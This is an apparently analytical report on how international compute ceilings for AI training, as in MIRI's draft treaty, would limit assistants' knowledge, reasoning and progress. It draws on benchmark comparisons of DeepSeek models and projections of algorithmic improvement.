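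Running costs also fall quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to another of Ord's essays, estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27 per cent took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate for a broader index is a factor of 73 each year, though the rates varied enormously. Under a ceiling on training compute, the fall would probably slow, because part of it comes from small models that learn from larger ones.

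Many scores of current small models already include long reasoning, so not all of these gains can be added to them. Scher, for instance, used each reasoning model's score at its highest reasoning effort. The remaining gains come mainly from repeated attempts, search, copies of a model working together, and tools.

Ord is also concerned that developers could use inference to improve the model itself. They would use search or long reasoning to get better answers from a model, train a new version to give those answers directly, and repeat the process, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. He is unsure whether this would work for language models, and noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet shown that it does. The training in each round would count toward a ceiling on training compute. Under the European Commission's rule, the inference used to produce the training data would also count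 if the data stayed private.

Limits on chips, unlike limits on training, would affect inference. MIRI's draft would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At a tenth of its peak speed, a cluster of that size could generate about 5 billion tokens a day with V4-Flash. Serving the 300 million users in the earlier example would take nearly 60 such clusters, so large services would probably move into monitored facilities. A small group could still run thousands of attempts at a problem on its own chips. Ord points out that inference is easier than training to spread across locations, which makes it harder to monitor. Separate attempts do not need to communicate, so a hundred small clusters can run them as well as one large cluster. Only a limit on the total number of chips would restrict this kind of distributed inference.

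## What a small training budget limits most

A low compute ceiling would limit an assistant's factual knowledge more than its reasoning. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash on about the same amount of text, but used four times as much compute for Pro. According to DeepSeek's figures in NVIDIA's model catalogue, at their highest reasoning effort Pro scored 87.5 per cent and Flash 86.2 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of the SimpleQA test of obscure facts, Pro scored 57.9 per cent and Flash 34.1.

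### Network size and training text

Training compute (C) equals 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Under a fixed ceiling, a developer who wants more of one must therefore accept less of the other. DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and some newer models have used two or three times as many. The table shows how many active parameters each ceiling allows at 15 trillion tokens.

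| Ceiling (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total weights in a mixture of experts | Training tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 1.1 billion | 37 billion | about 400 |
| 10^24 | 11 billion | 370 billion | about 40 |
| 10^25 | 111 billion | 3.7 trillion | about 4 |

The third column assumes 33 total weights for every active one, as in V4-Pro. The ratio was 18 in DeepSeek-V3 and 22 in V4-Flash. Developers can raise it by adding experts, without adding operations per token.

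DeepSeek went slightly further in September 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's main network has 552 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them to write each token. Another 196 billion are in a memory module called Engram, from which each token reads only a few entries. DeepSeek trained the model on 45 trillion tokens, which took about 4.3 × 10^24 operations if every training token used 16 billion weights.

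A ceiling on operations therefore limits total weights only indirectly, by limiting how much text can be used to train them. At 10^25 operations, the network in the table would train on about 4 tokens per weight. V4-Pro, which used almost exactly that many operations, has fewer weights and trained on more text, which gives about 21 tokens per weight.

### How much a network can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a network can hold by training it on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. Recording a birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, and recording all five attributes takes about 47. They used the accuracy of a trained network's answers to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored.

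In one set of experiments, networks of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which by one estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

Other experiments give different constants. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much training improved the networks' predictions of those strings. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in a test with random labels. The constant depends on what the network stores and how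 researchers count it, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

The weights in a mixture-of-experts network store facts almost as well as those in a dense network. When Allen-Zhu and Li used 32 experts, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3, although each token used 8.8 per cent of the weights. On these figures, a dense network trained with 10^23 operations on 15 trillion tokens could hold about 2 billion bits, a sixth of what Allen-Zhu and Li estimate for a 7-billion-parameter network. A mixture of experts with 37 billion weights could hold nearly 60 billion bits.

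Filling that space with useful knowledge is harder. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless, the networks stored 20 times less useful knowledge if each fact appeared 100 times, but only 1.3 times less if it appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. A developer with little compute should gain a lot from filtering text, labelling good sources and repeating rare facts. But these networks learned only invented biographies, while an assistant's weights must also encode language and skills.

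### Recall in real models

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, chief scientist of the assistant company Pine AI, tested 93 open models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. The models had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number of active parameters did.

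Newer models recalled obscure facts no better than older ones of the same size. After adjusting for size, recall scores rose by about 0.1 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero, while scores on the science test GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month. Better algorithms and data have thus made small models much better at reasoning without noticeably improving their recall of obscure facts.

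The first version of the paper, which Bojie Li produced with AI agents in about four days, had serious faults. *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a LessWrong post that reran the analysis, found ambiguous questions and a scoring rule that contradicted the paper's description. Correcting both cut the estimated size of the largest closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The finding that recall had not improved over time held up in every check in the post. Li has since revised the paper.

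Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested a different kind of fact. They asked each of 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and were relevant. Their formula for the quality of the answers, fitted to 16 dense models, is:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

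P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of published works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training text. Quality runs from 0 to 1. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives 0.04, 0.14 and 0.42 for dense networks with 1.1, 11 and 111 billion parameters. Counting all the weights in the matching mixtures of experts would raise these to 0.26, 0.61 and 0.87. These higher figures are overestimates, because mixtures of experts did worse in the tests than the formula predicts from their total weights.

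The formula explains only about 60 per cent of the variation. Smith also co-founded the service that checked the references, but his four co-authors handled the comparison with human reviewers, and the service had accepted no invented references.

The smallest models had learned very little of the literature. Llama 3.2 1B gave 215 references, of which the service could confirm 22. Eight of its nine political science references were the same 1971 book with different dates. The share of fully correct references rose with model size, from 30 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 63 per cent for the 70-billion version and 72 per cent for the 405-billion version. V4-Pro, the largest open model, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 published works. Smith and colleagues calculate that raising the second score to 0.90 would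 take a model with about 50 trillion parameters.

Increasing a model's size helps less with facts that rarely appear in the training text. *LMEnt* (2025) compares models of several sizes trained on identical text. Larger models learned more of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but they did barely better on rarer facts. A developer can therefore waste extra compute on a larger model if the text mentions the facts too rarely.

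The choice of training text can also matter more than model size. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports scores on the recall test TriviaQA. Within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, scores rise from 12.7 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters to 50.4 at 7 billion and 59.6 at 14 billion. But Google's Gemma 2 scored 68.0 with 9 billion parameters, while Falcon3 scored 18.9 with 10 billion. Phi-4's weakness on obscure facts likewise came partly from its training text.

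### Two sizes from the same generation

DeepSeek tested the V4 models before post-training under the same conditions as their predecessor, V3.2. Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* reproduces the company's scores.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Total weights | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| MMLU-Pro, hard exam questions (%) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
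| MMMLU, exam questions in several languages (%) | 87.9 | 88.8 | 90.3 |
| MultiLoKo, local knowledge in several languages (%) | 38.7 | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified, obscure facts (%) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |

V4-Flash has less than half the weights of V3.2 but beats it on all four tests, though only slightly on obscure facts. This is at odds with Bojie Li's finding, though DeepSeek trained Flash on about twice as much text as V3. However, Pro leads Flash by 25 points on obscure facts, compared with 5 on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek's model card on Hugging Face, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, describes the finished Flash as only "slightly behind on pure knowledge tasks", which is hard to reconcile with the 24-point gap on SimpleQA Verified.

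Reasoning before answering helps both models recall facts. It raised Flash's score from 23.1 to 34.1 per cent, which is still well below the 45.0 per cent Pro scored without reasoning.

V4.1-Flash may have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek says it matches V4-Pro on world knowledge before post-training, and credits better training data for part of the improvement. By the formula, Flash took less than half as much pre-training compute as Pro. It has 748 billion weights if its Engram memory counts, and on Bojie Li's trend a model of that size would score only about 5 points lower than one with 1.6 trillion. Good data could make up that difference, so the claim is plausible, but it rests on DeepSeek's own tests.

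### Languages, images, long documents and instructions

Model size seems to matter much less for working in another language than for knowing local facts. Flash trails Pro by 1.5 points on exam questions in several languages and by 9 points on local knowledge. These are averages, and the gaps may be larger for languages with little text online. Smith and colleagues tested only English, but they warn that such languages can have orders of magnitude less training text. By their formula, this lowers recall at any model size.

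Images use part of the training budget because the network processes them as tokens. V4.1-Flash reduces the number of image tokens by merging each block of nine image features into one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model beats the much larger Kimi K3 on visual reasoning and on reading professional charts, but remains clearly behind the largest closed systems on images overall. The model does not take audio, so these results don't show how much compute audio would need.

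Both V4 models can take a million tokens of text, so the length of document a model accepts does not depend on its size. The computation needed for long documents depends largely on how the network compares tokens. In V4.1-Flash, writing a token takes only a quarter more computation with a million tokens of context than with 4,000. These figures don't show whether a small network uses the details in a long document as accurately as a large one.

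Post-training seems to matter more than size for following instructions. Phi-4 is as large as Qwen 2.5 14B but trails it on IFEval by far more than Qwen trails the much larger GPT-4o. Each IFEval request contains only a few instructions, so a small model might fall further behind larger ones on a request with dozens.

### Long tasks

A larger model that is slightly more accurate on single questions can be much more reliable on long tasks, because mistakes add up over many steps. If a model makes an uncorrected mistake in 1 per cent of steps, it completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. Halving the error rate raises this to 61 per cent.

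The first versions of the two V4 models fit this pattern. Codersera's *deepseek v4 pro vs flash* collected scores in which Flash trails Pro by only 1.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in real software, but by 11 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests longer jobs done through a computer's command line. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Pro at 1554 and Flash at 1388 on its test of office work. If the ratings work as they do in chess, Pro's work would beat Flash's about 72 per cent of the time.

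Further training then raised Flash above the original Pro. The scores below come from NVIDIA's page on an updated Flash labelled 0731, and cover NL2Repo, a coding test, and a newer version of Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | NL2Repo |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, first version | 61.8 | 39.4 |
| V4-Pro, first version | 72.1 | 38.5 |
| V4-Flash, updated | 82.7 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 85.0 | 69.7 |

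If DeepSeek kept the same network, as the name suggests, further training raised the Terminal-Bench score by 21 points, twice the original gap between Flash and Pro. The same training might have improved Pro too, so size could still matter when both models receive it. Opus 4.8 was still well ahead on NL2Repo.

DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and other tests of coding and office work. The company used no new post-training algorithms and attributes the progress to automatically generated tasks and more training on them. MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 operations would allow about 960 billion tokens of reinforcement learning for a network with 13 billion active parameters.

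These results apply mainly to training limits near 10^25 operations. V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash both took more than 2 × 10^24 operations to train, so their success does not show that a model with 1 billion active parameters could do the same tasks.

### Whether search can replace knowledge

Search can supply much of the missing knowledge when the user asks for a specific published fact. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for the rarest topics, where a model's memory is least reliable. Search would also catch many of the invented references in their study, since the model could look up each title.

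Search helps less when nothing prompts a model to look for the information it lacks. An assistant that has never learned that two medicines interact is unlikely to search for the interaction unless the user asks. V4.1-Flash's results are consistent with this. It does well on ordinary coding and office tasks, but DeepSeek reports that it falls behind much larger models on scientific tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which need expert knowledge. This evidence is only indirect, because larger models may also be better at the reasoning in those tasks.

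A model must also judge whether the information it finds is correct. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models passages that contradicted well-known facts. Larger models were more likely to answer from memory, although the results varied a lot between model families. A small model is therefore more likely to repeat a mistake on a web page, but also to accept a correct page when its memory is wrong or out of date.

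Small models also have trouble with conflicting sources. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure facts with more than one documented answer. Without searching, open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave all the answers 5.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 52.4 per cent for the best model with more than a trillion parameters. A small model that finds one of these answers online may not know to look for another.

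## How far assistants could improve under each ceiling

If a ceiling of 10^24 operations had taken effect at the start of 2026 and research had continued, assistants trained under it would probably match GPT-5's benchmark score within about two years, or sooner if developers could learn from stronger models. If a treaty also restricted research, it could take seven years or more. These figures are rough calculations from published estimates, not published forecasts. They use the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark results, C = k × ln F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of algorithms and data.

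### What a tenfold lower ceiling costs

The central estimates are k = 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year. Cutting F tenfold lowers C by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, which is about 9 ECI points. Better methods make up that loss in about 1.3 years, so an assistant limited to 10^23 operations would trail one limited to 10^25 by about 2.6 years.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, so an improvement of that size would take about 3.5 years at fixed compute. OpenAI needed only 2.4 years, but it probably used about three times as much compute for GPT-5. The table shows the same calculation for two of Meta's model families.

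| Source of the values | k | Rise in b per year | Years lost per tenfold cut | Years 10^23 trails 10^25 | Years for a GPT-4 to GPT-5 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The uncertainty is wider than the table shows. For LLaMA 2, the 95 per cent interval for the rise in b runs from 0.05 to 0.47 a year. At the lower end, a tenfold cut would delay progress by nine years.

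Using the same data, Ho and colleagues found that the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. If better methods and data supplied 0.297 units of that, growing compute supplied the rest. A compute ceiling would then cut the pace nearly in half, even if research continued as before.

They also related capability to METR's time horizon, which grows about 40-fold with each unit of capability. By that relation, a tenfold cut in compute shortens the horizon about fourfold, somewhat more than the factor of 2.8 from Whitfill and colleagues. At fixed compute, the horizon would triple each year, compared with a 7.6-fold yearly increase for the most capable models.

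### Comparing the formula with recent models

The central estimate is a gain of about 7 ECI points a year at fixed compute. The table compares this with the gains between pairs of models trained with similar amounts of compute. The last column uses the formula to remove the effect of any difference in compute.

| Earlier model | Later model | Time between them | Gain (ECI points) | Gain per year | Gain per year at equal compute |
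|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (4.0 × 10^24 FLOP) | Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24) | 8 months | 6.0 | 9 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (4.0 × 10^24) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2 × 10^24) | 6 months | 4.3 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25, speculative) | 29 months | 24.0 | 10 | 8 |
| Phi-4 (9.3 × 10^23) | Qwen 3.5 Flash (about 6.5 × 10^23) | 14 months | 13.7 | 12 | 13 |

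R1 scored 142.2, and given K2.5's margin of error alone, the gain could be from 3 to 13 points. All four pairs are at or above the predicted rate, though, and two other results from Ho and colleagues suggest the central estimate is slightly low for recent years.

A different choice of models gives another estimate. The central estimate follows the models that were most capable at release, which often used the most compute. A ceiling would instead favour developers who get the most from each operation. Among the models with the highest b, the compute needed for a given capability fell about 9× a year (range 3× to 40×), which corresponds to a rise in b of about 0.37 a year.

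The other piece of evidence is that the best models appear to have improved faster after April 2024, by 0.69 units a year compared with 0.35 before. If compute kept growing at its average pace, better methods and data accounted for about 0.44 of the 0.69 units. This evidence is weaker, because the test that dated the change also detected accelerations in 38 per cent of simulated histories that had none.

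### Three cases

The rise in b of 0.3 to 0.4 a year occurred when nearly every developer could learn from stronger models and research was unrestricted. Either condition could change under a worldwide ceiling. The formula treats k and F as constant, so the cases below differ only in how fast b rises.

- **Stronger models remain available.** b rises by 0.4 a year, with a range from 0.3 to 0.5, until the new models match the best old ones. After that there is nobody left to copy, and b rises at the slower rate of the next case. The central value is the median gain that Ho and colleagues observed at fixed compute.
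- **Stronger models are gone, but research continues.** b rises by 0.2 a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.3. This means that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 3.3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates near that rate: a halving every eight months from Epoch AI, about 4× a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and about 3× from *Price of Progress*, another paper by Gundlach and colleagues.
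- **Stronger models are gone and research is restricted.** b rises by 0.05 a year, with a range from 0 to 0.1. No data exist for this case, so the numbers are a guess. They are above zero because Scher and colleagues expect some progress despite a ban, and because developers could still find better combinations of permitted methods.

The projections start in January 2026. Scaling Kimi K2.5's score to 10^25 operations gives 150, and the formula then gives 141 for 10^24 and 133 for 10^23. The last figure is plausible, since Phi-3-mini's 2024 score comes to 130 to 134 when adjusted for compute and raised by 7 to 9 points a year. The figure for 10^24 may be too low, because Qwen 3.5 Flash seems to have scored 145 with less compute. The strongest old model in the calculation is GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159. The table shows the projected scores for January 2029.

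| Ceiling (FLOP) | Score at the start | Stronger models available | No stronger models, research continues | No stronger models, research restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 150 | 168 (163 to 174) | 164 (157 to 171) | 154 (150 to 157) |
| 10^24 | 141 | 164 (160 to 169) | 155 (148 to 162) | 145 (141 to 148) |
| 10^23 | 133 | 160 (153 to 164) | 146 (139 to 153) | 136 (133 to 139) |

The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in b. The starting scores could be several points off, and a different k would change the differences between the rows.

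Assistants that can learn from stronger models reach GPT-5's score of 150 in about one year under a 10^24 ceiling and about two years under a 10^23 ceiling. Without stronger models to learn from, they take about two years (range 1.2 to 3.7) and four years (range 2.5 to 7.6), respectively. If research is restricted too, the central estimates rise to about 7 and 15 years, and with no progress in b, assistants would never reach 150 under either ceiling.

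The first case may overestimate what very small training budgets can achieve. It assumes that a model trained with 10^23 operations can learn everything its teachers can do, but in practice student models often cannot imitate a much stronger teacher well. The second case may start too high, because today's scores already include what small models learned from larger ones. A developer who had to train without any text from larger models would begin lower, and each 0.2 units lost this way would add a year's delay.

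MIRI's draft treaty combines features of the first and third cases, since it would leave old models in use but restrict research. If its list of approved techniques included learning from an old model's outputs, assistants trained under the ceiling would approach the old models' capabilities for two or three years and then nearly stop improving. If the list excluded it, the third case would better describe their progress from the start.

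The treaty in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* would take effect one to two years after the article was written. At 0.3 to 0.4 units a year, that delay alone would add 7 to 18 points to what each ceiling allows on its first day.

### What would stay fixed and what would keep moving

| Case | Fixed | Still moving |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger models available | Training compute per model; the level of the old models, apart from limited post-training | Methods and data; the scores of new models; inference compute and tools |
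| No stronger models, research continues | Training compute per model; the level of the best available teacher, until new models raise it | Methods and data, more slowly; inference compute and tools |
| No stronger models, research restricted | Training compute per model; the list of permitted training methods | Inference compute and tools; prompting; whatever research escapes the ban |

If the old models stayed in use, users would notice little improvement at first, because they would still be the best assistants. In the central projection, new models overtake the old ones after about one year under a 10^25 ceiling, two years under 10^24 and three years under 10^23.

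Knowledge of obscure facts would change least in every case, because it depends mostly on the number of weights. The projected scores are therefore a better guide to how well an assistant reasons, codes and answers exam questions than to what it remembers.

Prompting methods can improve even when training does not. Scher and colleagues want the technical body in their proposed treaty to track these methods, since a new way of instructing an old model could make it much better at some dangerous task. A limit on training compute would not capture such a change.

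### What ten times more compute buys

ECI points are a poor measure of what an assistant can do at work. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to express gains in human terms. A ceiling limits training compute, but effective compute also depends on the efficiency of the methods, which can still rise.

Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute could bring three times as many copies of a model, each running 1.25 times as fast and better at its work. The improvement in quality is like moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th best. He prefers to measure it as a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, which would put a median worker ahead of about 88 per cent of colleagues.

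He derives this partly from exams that both people and models have taken. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and by 0.5 on the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, which is used for college admission. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. The gap of 8 to 13 points between their ECI scores implies a similar factor of about 8 to 28, at 9 points per tenfold increase in effective compute.

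Other comparisons give larger gains. The link between brain size and IQ in people suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. Greenblatt calls the whole exercise speculative. He also designed it for AI systems that already match top human experts, and he is unsure how quickly further gains in ability stop being useful at that level.

His estimate implies large differences between the ceilings, since a hundredfold difference in compute is worth about 2.4 standard deviations. If an assistant trained with 10^25 operations worked at the 98th percentile of a profession, one trained with 10^23 by the same methods would be at about the 34th. The assistant trained with more compute would not also gain the copies and extra speed, because those come from reducing the compute needed to run an assistant, and a larger network needs more.

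The rise in b then determines how long a tenfold gain in effective compute takes under the ceiling. It takes about one year in the first case, two in the second and nearly eight in the third.

### Whether the ceiling would have to come down

Barnett warns that continued algorithmic progress may limit how well compute governance works. A ceiling low enough to prevent a dangerous capability today will no longer prevent it once developers need less compute to produce it. To keep capability at its starting level, a 10^24 ceiling would have to fall after three years to about 3 × 10^21 in the first case, about 3 × 10^22 in the second, and 4 × 10^23 in the third.

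MIRI chose the 10^24 limit to prevent superintelligence, not to prevent any advance on today's models, which someone worried about job losses might want. It expects the dangerous level of capability to be somewhat above the current frontier but does not know how far above. It therefore describes its numbers as two gambles. The first is that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 operations and the methods that exist when the treaty begins, and the second is that illegal research will not make 10^22 operations enough.

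The draft treaty lets its technical body revise the thresholds based on tests of models trained within the limits. In an emergency, the body's director-general can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it. All parties meet every three years to review the treaty. In the second case, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 36-fold between two such meetings, so the director-general would often have to use the emergency power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the interval between meetings may need to be shorter.

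Lowering the ceiling eventually becomes impractical. A ban much below MIRI's reporting threshold of 10^22 would begin to affect hobbyists and other ordinary users. A 10^24 ceiling lowered to keep pace with progress would reach 10^22 in about four years in the second case and about fifteen in the third. The limit on unmonitored chips has the same problem. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues assume, their limit of 16 H100 chips would have to fall below one chip after three years. They conclude that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible, and that research therefore has to stop as well.

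Their threefold rate is also conservative compared with MIRI's later estimate of 16× to 60× for catch-up progress. At 16× a year, the capability of a 10^24 model would be available at 10^22 in about 20 months. But a catch-up rate cannot be projected over many years of a ban. Steady averages may also understate progress that comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues point out that the Transformer delivered roughly two years' worth of progress at once, and that inspectors might get little warning of a similar discovery during a ban.

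*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts that efficiency gains weaken the link between a fixed threshold and risk, but expects the change to be gradual. It recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer examination. That suits a law like the EU AI Act, under which regulators can examine a model after training, but not a ban meant to prevent the model from existing.

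### Whether progress would slow sharply

Others think a fixed ceiling would limit progress much more than these projections imply. Forethought thinks so because many past efficiency gains came from methods that work best in large runs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes estimates that the smaller improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than 10×. Over about seven and a half years, that is at most 1.4× a year, or about 0.05 units. If nothing else could improve, the second case would look like the third, and a 10^24 assistant would need more than seven years to match GPT-5.

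The formula assumes equal savings at every scale, and Ho and colleagues say they lack the data to test that assumption. If k rises over time instead of b, assistants under a 10^25 ceiling would improve faster than those under 10^23, and the 2.6-year gap between them would widen.

However, Byrnes's figure leaves out better data and post-training, which probably matter more. Epoch AI suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. Improving data does not require a stronger model, so a rate near 0.05 while research continued would mean improvements to data had also run out.

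The same point makes a research ban harder to design. MIRI's draft would allow restrictions on data curation and data generation, but MIRI expects its controls to limit improvements in data quality only to some extent. Cleaning up documents for a search engine involves much of the same work as preparing training text, so inspectors would have trouble telling the two apart.

Automated research is the biggest reason the slow projections could be too slow. Greenblatt's median guess is that AI systems able to do all the work of an AI company's researchers would raise effective compute about a millionfold in their first year through better software alone. In the formula, that is 2.3 units, more than twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. His scenario assumes a company that runs the equivalent of a million researchers and can train as it likes. Under a ceiling, methods that help only in large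 runs would be useless. But even a hundredth of the gain, a factor of 10,000, would add about 35 ECI points, four times the loss from a tenfold cut in the ceiling.
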